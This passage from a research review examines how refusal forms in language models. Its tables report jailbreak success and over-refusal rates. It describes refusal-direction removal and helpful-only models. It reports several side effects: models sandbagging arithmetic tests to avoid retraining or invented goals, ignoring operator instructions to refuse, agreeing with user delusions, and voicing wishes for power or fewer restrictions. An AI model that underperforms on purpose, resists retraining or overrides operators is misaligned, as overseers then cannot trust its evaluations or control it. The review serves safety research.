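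With the persona and PAIR attacks, a strong harm signal returned while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to change it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that when the marker that opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through a response, it exposes a clear safety signal and triggers stronger refusals.

HARC trains the harm and refusal signals to activate together on harmful requests and responses, and to stay inactive on harmless ones. A KL penalty keeps harmless responses close to the original model's. Chua and colleagues compared HARC with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Attack success is an average over four attacks, and CoCoNot is another over-refusal test.

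| Model | Training | Attack success | Refusal, XSTest | Refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

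HARC was safer and less prone to over-refusal than the supervised runs, but those runs had no KL penalty, which may explain part of the difference. HARC also depends on the model's existing ability to recognize harmful requests. On Llama, it reduced the success rate of code-disguised requests only from 35.0% to 29.0%.

Recognition and refusal may also develop at different times. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked OLMo-3, an open model with public checkpoints, through pretraining and later training. The model's representation of moral content was nearly complete by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated that representation by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it almost unchanged. But the final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, so post-training had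 built most of it.

Refusal in OLMo-3 depended on a narrow harm signal and made little use of the broader moral content, whereas refusal in Llama-3.1-8B did use that content. If refusal usually forms this late in training, the choice between joint and separate post-training may affect refusal more than it affects recognition.

### Where three training methods put refusal

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to showing how the training method changes these internals. To locate refusal in their supervised, reasoning and ORPO models, they ran each model on a harmful prompt, replaced some activations with those from a harmless prompt, and measured how much its preference for refusing changed.

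The experiments covered attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The table also shows accuracy on 200 MMLU questions. Where two figures appear, repeated measurements of the same model gave different results.

| Base model | Training | Strongest influence on refusal | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
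| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | One attention head, which suppressed it | 47.8% | 59.6% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | One late MLP block | 45.3% | 42.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | Many MLP blocks | 21.8% | 34.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | Many components, about equally | 44.2% | 36.0% | 52.5–53.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | A few MLP blocks | 38.6% | 0.8% | 41.0–43.0% |
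| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | Many components, about equally | 3.4% | 31.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | MLP blocks | 35.3% | 62.4% | 55.5–59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | MLP blocks, one of which suppressed it | 36.6% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | MLP blocks | 18.8% | 32.0% | 49.5–57.0% |

In all three models, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers under supervised fine-tuning and ORPO but rose gradually under training with reasoning. Part of this difference may be timing, since a model that reasons first can decide later whether to refuse. ORPO's different training data may also have affected the model's internals.

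Refusal learned through plain supervised fine-tuning looks most like a habit. On Llama, this training cut WildJailbreak attack success by only 8 points from the base model's 55.5%, while over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 59.6%. Role-play attacks still succeeded 65% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues link this weakness to the model's reliance on attention heads, which earlier research found sensitive to particular words.

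Losses in capability are harder to judge because the team reports no MMLU scores for the base models. With 200 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, and the two measurements of Qwen with ORPO differ by 7.5 points. Gemma shows the clearest difference, with reasoning lowering accuracy by about 10 points compared with plain supervised fine-tuning. But that model also wrote out reasoning when asked for only a letter, which may have affected its score. On Qwen, the reasoning version scored highest.

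### Why no method had all three properties

Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal that does not depend on only a few components, can be strengthened without harming capability, and can be corrected through small, local edits. None of the three methods achieved all three goals.

Llama failed the capability test under every method. A moderate shift toward refusal cut the supervised version's MMLU score from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a stronger one cut it to zero. In Gemma, similar shifts left MMLU scores almost unchanged. They reduced WildJailbreak attack success by 18.8 points in the reasoning version, but only when applied to the layers with the strongest refusal signal. Those layers came before the layers where replacing activations affected refusal most. In Qwen's supervised version, a large shift cut attack success from 32.8% to 5.6% but lowered the MMLU score from 59.0% to 30.0%.

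Local edits were less successful. Adjusting one attention head made Llama's output incoherent and did little for Gemma. In Gemma's supervised version, many components had similar effects, so the others could compensate for a change to one. This suggests that a single edit is less able to correct refusal when the model spreads it more evenly across components.

The rest of the argument is weaker. The team faults the reasoning version for its extra computation and Gemma's ORPO version for over-refusal, but neither fault concerns one of the three properties. Adjusting all the selected layers in that ORPO model cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% with little change in attack success or MMLU. The results cover nine models and do not prove that the properties are incompatible. Small differences are also uncertain, since 7% of harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance when the team reran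 the Gemma ORPO model.

### Training several refusal mechanisms

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) build redundancy into a model's refusal mechanism. They argue that current models fail open, because suppressing one refusal direction is often enough to make them comply. A fail-closed model would keep refusing even after losing part of that mechanism.

The method works in rounds. Each round finds a direction the model relies on to refuse, then trains the model to refuse harmful prompts without that direction or any found earlier, so it has to learn another way to refuse. During this training, a KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. This is joint training on 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 from XSTest.

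The team tested five models from 2 to 14 billion parameters against six jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts. But the 88.5% figure gives equal weight to ordinary Alpaca prompts and borderline XSTest prompts. The average of the published XSTest results alone is less favorable. The last column gives Youden's J, with every failed attack counted as a refusal.

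| Defense | Attack success | Refusal, XSTest | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 7.6% | 64 points |
| Examples that recover from a harmful opening | 11.1% | 41.2% | 48 points |
| CAT, adversarial changes to the input's internal form | 4.5% | 53.6% | 42 points |
| LAT, adversarial changes to activations | 2.1% | 38.8% | 59 points |
| DeepRefusal, training with one direction suppressed | 3.3% | 40.4% | 56 points |
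| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 20.4% | 78 points |

Fail-closed training nearly tripled over-refusal on XSTest, but it was the only defense that separated harmful prompts from borderline ones better than the original models did. Llama 2 did worst, refusing 54% of the XSTest prompts it was tested on. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 50 prompts, and they may favor fail-closed training, which used the other 200 as training data. Attacks succeeded less often against fail-closed training than against LAT, but the difference was not statistically significant.

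Gemma2-2B answered 40.8% of harmless prompts when the loss term for harmless examples was removed. Giving that term twice its standard weight raised the share to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

Tests on Llama3-8B support the claim of redundancy. Suppressing all ten directions raised its compliance with harmful prompts from 0% to only 1%. In a version trained with just the latest direction suppressed in each round, compliance reached 97%. However, the last five directions were barely active in normal use, so the model may have fewer than ten working mechanisms of this kind. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms that their method cannot detect. Such redundancy would probably also make mistaken refusals harder to correct with a small edit.

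### Comparing joint and separate training

These studies change the training objective or add a defense. Few compare the internals of language models trained jointly and separately on the same data. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* compares joint and staged training only by the models' behavior. Tanwar and Atanasova studied shared neurons in reward models, and Sam and colleagues used probes to compare starting points in pretraining.

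A direct comparison would begin with one saved base model. Repeating the pretraining is not enough, because Chang and colleagues found that even runs with the same random seed produced models with noticeably different weaknesses to jailbreaks. From the shared base, researchers would train joint, helpfulness-first, refusal-first and merged versions on the same examples, with several seeds for each. They would then measure:

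- whether a probe trained on some types of harm recognizes others, and distinguishes them from borderline prompts;
- how closely the refusal signal follows the harm signal, especially when the model makes an error;
- how far the changes from training extend beyond the opening words;
- how much refusal survives when part of its mechanism stops working.

All versions would then go through the same fine-tuning on harmless data to test whether any of these measurements predicts how much refusal each version loses. If helpfulness training after refusal training weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, a few refusal examples might be enough to repair the model. If merging weakened both signals, the developer would probably need to teach the model to recognize harmful requests again, using both harmful and borderline examples.

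## What happens when refusal is trained out

Researchers can also study refusal by removing it. If refusal is a habit separate from the model's other values, a model that loses it will fulfil harmful requests but otherwise behave as before, for example by being honest, responding kindly to distressed users and following an operator's rules. If refusal and those values depend on each other, removing refusal will change them too.

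Results from training refusal out of a model are hard to interpret because the training usually uses answers that fulfil harmful requests. The model stops refusing and practices harmful conduct at the same time, and either could change its values.

### Why developers keep helpful-only models

Developers train helpful-only models to comply with every request so that they can measure dangerous capabilities that refusals would hide. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the fully trained model refused the tasks, while the helpful-only version attempted them but fell well short of running a campaign on its own.

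A helpful-only version of a model is an imperfect guide to what the finished model can do. Anthropic took several scores on biological weapons tasks for the model behind Fable 5.1 from a helpful-only version, because refusals tended to lower the finished model's scores. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Expert testers also found that the helpful-only version made overoptimistic plans and presented guesses as figures. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the finished model too, but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only one.

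Developers also use helpful-only models to write and judge training data, as in Constitutional AI. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* that safety-trained models make poor judges when the developer wants a different safety policy. In their example, the policy allows information about dangerous substances if it is easy to find on the web. A safety-trained model still marked such an answer as harmful, while a helpful-only model applied the policy.

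A broader test used 196 pairs of responses in which the more helpful one was unsafe and the other was safe. The helpful-only model picked the more helpful response with 29% higher accuracy than the best alternative. However, the unsafe response was correct in every pair, so a judge that always preferred harmful answers would get a perfect score. The test shows that the model can judge responses without penalizing harm, but not that it can apply a strict policy when asked to.

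### Side effects in existing models

In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, an AI safety research training program, tested five helpful-only models. One was Jinx, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Another was a Qwen3.5 model with its refusal direction removed, and the other three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude.

| Helpful-only model | Main side effects |
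|---|---|
| Jinx | Severe misalignment, regret after complying, agreement with delusions |
| Qwen3.5 without its refusal direction | Some misalignment, agreement with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasional misalignment, agreement with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Frequent leftover refusals, regret after complying |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Some leftover refusals, agreement with delusions, more deliberate underperformance |

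The misalignment resembled emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and reproduces the original case, in which GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. Jinx's replies suggested crimes to users, expressed a wish for world domination and sometimes included invented instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4's replies were much milder and mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that the model could help users better.

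Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often fulfilled a harmful request and then, when the user asked about it, called their own answer inappropriate. This suggests that training had changed what they did without giving them a consistent view of what they should do.

Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A model that had only lost the habit of refusing should still be able to refuse when instructed, so these models seem to have learned a new habit of complying that overrides the operator's instructions. Learning never to turn down a request may also teach a model never to challenge what the user believes, which could explain the agreement with delusions.

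Removing refusal from Qwen3.5 exposed a political slant but did not correct it. With reasoning turned on, the original model refused 21% of questions on sensitive topics in Chinese politics and answered 72.5% from the Chinese Communist Party's point of view. The version without its refusal direction refused none of them and answered 96.5% from the party's point of view.

### Three models before and after

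Nobody outside the developers knows exactly how the existing models were trained, so the researchers also trained refusal out of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with math problems to maintain ability. This produced many of the same side effects. All three models very often expressed regret, agreed too readily with users and ignored instructions to refuse. Misalignment generally increased as training continued. Haiku's misalignment was subtle and mostly consisted of wishing for greater capabilities.

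As a control, the researchers replaced the harmful examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of harmless data. The control models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so further training alone does not explain the side effects. But the main experiment both removed refusal and taught the models to write harmful answers, and the control cannot separate the effects of the two.

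The content and tone of the answers seem to matter. When the researchers kept the harmful requests the same but took the answers from different models, the amount of misalignment changed. In an informal, week-long experiment, another researcher found far less misalignment after training on plain answers than on openly obedient or enthusiastic ones. These differences would be hard to explain if loss of refusal were the only cause.

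The loss of refusal carried over to Chinese, although all the training to remove it was in English. In Chinese, the Qwen models complied with most StrongREJECT requests, refused fewer politically sensitive questions, and in some cases gave fewer answers that favored the party. Refusal therefore seems to rely on largely the same mechanisms in both languages, although the experiment does not show whether the models originally learned it in one language or both.

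The researchers also started from base models, which had received no safety training. After training only on harmless math conversations, some of these models followed instructions on other topics but often refused harmful requests. They had apparently learned from their pretraining text that an assistant refuses such requests. Training base models to comply tended to cause more misalignment than training finished assistants to do so. Earlier safety training may therefore protect a model's other values even when its refusals disappear.

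### Adding a written character

The researchers then wrote a constitution for a helpful-only assistant, describing a consistent character that complies with harmful requests but does not want to cause harm. They trained one set of models on compliance and on questions about this character, and another set on both of these plus synthetic documents about the character.

Both sets of models kept complying with harmful requests but showed less misalignment and less regret than the models trained only to comply. They were also better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, and the Qwen versions gave less slanted answers about Chinese politics. Since compliance stayed high, a model can lose its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned, but only if the training gives it some other account of why it complies.

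A related experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) supports this explanation. Models trained on documents about different written specifications could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. Similarly, a model trained on the same examples of compliance could learn either that it follows a policy or that it does not care about harm, depending on its earlier training.

To check whether their training had only hidden the misalignment, the researchers gave the models harmful requests before asking them questions about seeking power. The document-trained models became slightly more misaligned but were still much less misaligned than the other helpful-only models. The researchers also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently.

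Some side effects remained:

- The models still often agreed with users' delusions, although the training included material meant to prevent this.
- They showed less sympathy. When a user mentioned a bereavement and asked an unrelated question, Haiku answered the question and ignored the loss. A system prompt asking for compassion partly corrected this.
- They were more misaligned when they answered without reasoning first.
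- They did not fully adopt the new character, and sometimes described themselves as trained to be harmless.

The document-trained models also sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, much more than the original models or the other helpful-only versions. In the test, the models received easy arithmetic problems and a document implying that a high score would lead to retraining. They reasoned in writing that doing well would interfere with the goal in their system prompt, so they gave wrong answers. Some did this even without an assigned goal, inventing one such as being deployed or avoiding retraining.

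Commitment to an assigned goal explains part of this. Anthropic's helpful-only Opus 4.5 also put the goal ahead of accuracy, whereas the original Opus 4.5 often recognized the situation as a test and rejected the premise. But it does not explain the invented goals, or why the models trained only on questions about the character were less affected. The documents may have made goals and retraining more prominent in the models' reasoning, but the researchers did not isolate the cause. This behavior matters because a helpful-only model that sandbags is unreliable for measuring dangerous capabilities.

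### OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o

OpenAI's experiment seems at first to contradict these results. Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary GPT-4o with a helpful-only version that had never learned to refuse, using 44 questions designed to bring out misalignment. The helpful-only model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few areas, so they concluded that it was not generally misaligned.

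About half of those answers recommended suicide to users who had asked ordinary questions about a problem in their lives, and most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless advice. Wang and colleagues think these answers were a side effect of the helpful-only training, which had taught the model to give such content on request.

The two studies also define misalignment differently. Wang and colleagues counted only malicious, illegal or unethical content, and excluded a wish for more power on its own. Much of what the 2026 researchers found in Sonnet 4 and Haiku was a wish for fewer restrictions or greater capabilities, which Wang and colleagues would probably not have counted. Jinx would have counted as misaligned under either definition. The models' histories also differ, because GPT-4o's helpful-only version never had refusals to remove, whereas the 2026 researchers mostly started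 with models that did.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o on incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree, so earlier safety training offered little protection. But when reinforcement learning rewarded incorrect answers in o3-mini, a reasoning model, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

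The starting model may matter more in reinforcement learning, because a safety-trained model would rarely produce malicious text for training to reward. Whether earlier refusal training protects a model may therefore depend on the type of training that follows.

Training on harmless data could also make the helpful-only GPT-4o more misaligned. After training on some ordinary human-written datasets, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original 7%, though the bad answers were mostly of the same kinds as before. Training on correct synthetic advice lowered the score or left it about the same. Developers who fine-tune a helpful-only model for a new use should therefore test it again, even if the new data look safe.

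### Removing or adding one kind of refusal

Removing refusal in only one area and measuring it in others can show whether refusals in different areas depend on each other. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) did this with two 7-billion-parameter models in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. Their "general safety" category covers dangerous requests other than cyberattacks.

| Model and test | Before | After removing cybersecurity refusals | After removing general safety refusals |
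|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Mistral, general safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% |
| Mistral, bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Mistral, XSTest | 42.0% | 44.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen, general safety | 98.0% | 91.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen, bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen, XSTest | 51.5% | 47.0% | 10.5% |

Training out general safety refusals lowered them and cybersecurity refusals by about the same number of points. Training out cybersecurity refusals had much smaller effects outside cybersecurity. In Qwen, removing general safety refusals also lowered over-refusal on XSTest by 41 points, so mistaken refusals seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms as correct ones. The side effects may have been larger in that run because it changed all of Qwen's weights, while the other runs changed only small adapters.

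The spread of refusals from one area to another also appears in the models' internal activations. In Mistral, the activation pattern for general safety overlapped with those for all the other areas, while the cybersecurity pattern overlapped mainly with general safety. These overlaps match the side effects, but two patterns measured at one layer are too few to establish a rule.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusal, and a model that refuses fewer questions about religion has not necessarily become prejudiced. Their results show that refusals in different areas are connected, but leave open whether losing them changes a model's values.

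Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested the reverse by adding safety training to a helpful-only version of Mistral-7B that gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples, all about either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful of these narrowly trained models gave about 56 points fewer harmful responses across a broad set of harms. Harmful responses also fell in categories that had been filtered out of the training data.

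Part of that gain could be indiscriminate refusal, because the team did not test borderline prompts. But the safety examples, which the team wrote using four different constitutions, also changed the models' answers about ethics. On 360 statements about moral beliefs, models trained on examples from a constitution based on consequences agreed more with utilitarian views, while those trained on examples from one based on moral duties agreed more with duty-based views. The pattern was weaker for a constitution that required deference to humans. These are stated beliefs rather than actions, but training that taught only refusal would not be expected to change them.

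### Deeper values or linked ones

One interpretation is that a model's values can remain after its refusals are trained out. A model that expresses regret after a harmful answer still seems to classify the answer as wrong, and its activations can still encode harmfulness when refusal fails. Qwen's answers kept their political slant after it stopped refusing, and GPT-4o's helpful-only version behaved normally on most questions.

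Regret is weak evidence, though, because an apology may be just a phrase that assistants learn to produce when someone questions their conduct, and it does not stop the model from complying next time. The 2026 study trained emotion probes on one Qwen model to look for hidden distress. Harmful answers activated the "guilty" and "desperate" probes more than harmless ones did, but the probes for "calm" and other positive states were generally more active. These internal signals roughly matched the calm tone of the text, so they are little evidence that the model was suppressing strong values.

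The other interpretation is that values and refusal are linked, so changing one changes the other. The misalignment after anti-refusal training and the changes in moral beliefs after narrow safety training both support this. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behavior, even when the training covered a single domain.

The link may be explained by the character the model takes itself to be playing. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature for a "toxic persona" that was active in all their emergently misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the misaligned models. A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, points to features with the opposite effect. On this account, a model trained to fulfill harmful requests may infer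 that it is a character with bad values, unless its training offers another explanation for fulfilling them.

This account fits the evidence better than either simple interpretation. It explains why harmful answers can spread misalignment, why a written character reduced misalignment while compliance stayed high, and why tone might matter. But the helpful-only constitution study did not measure persona features in its models, so the connection between the two lines of work is still a hypothesis.

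### What removal says about how refusal was learned

The ease of training out a refusal habit is poor evidence that the habit was shallow or taught separately from everything else, because a small amount of training can reverse a broad change as well as a narrow one. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to eliminate misalignment that was caused by training on insecure code and had affected the model's behavior on many subjects.

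The side effects of removing refusal are just as ambiguous. If a model becomes misaligned when it loses refusal, it may have learned refusal together with its other values, or it may have learned them separately and the harmful new training data changed both. Removing refusal shows how a finished model responds to a particular kind of training, and models originally trained differently could respond the same way.

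Researchers could narrow the possibilities by removing refusal in the same way from jointly trained and separately trained copies of one base model. If only the jointly trained copies lost other values, that would be evidence that joint training had tied refusal to those values. None of these studies made that comparison, and the public information about how the Claude and Qwen models were trained is not detailed enough to substitute for it.

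Even that experiment would not capture all the refusal behavior the model had before safety training. Some base models refused harmful requests after being fine-tuned only on math conversations, so a separate refusal stage may be strengthening a tendency that began in pretraining.
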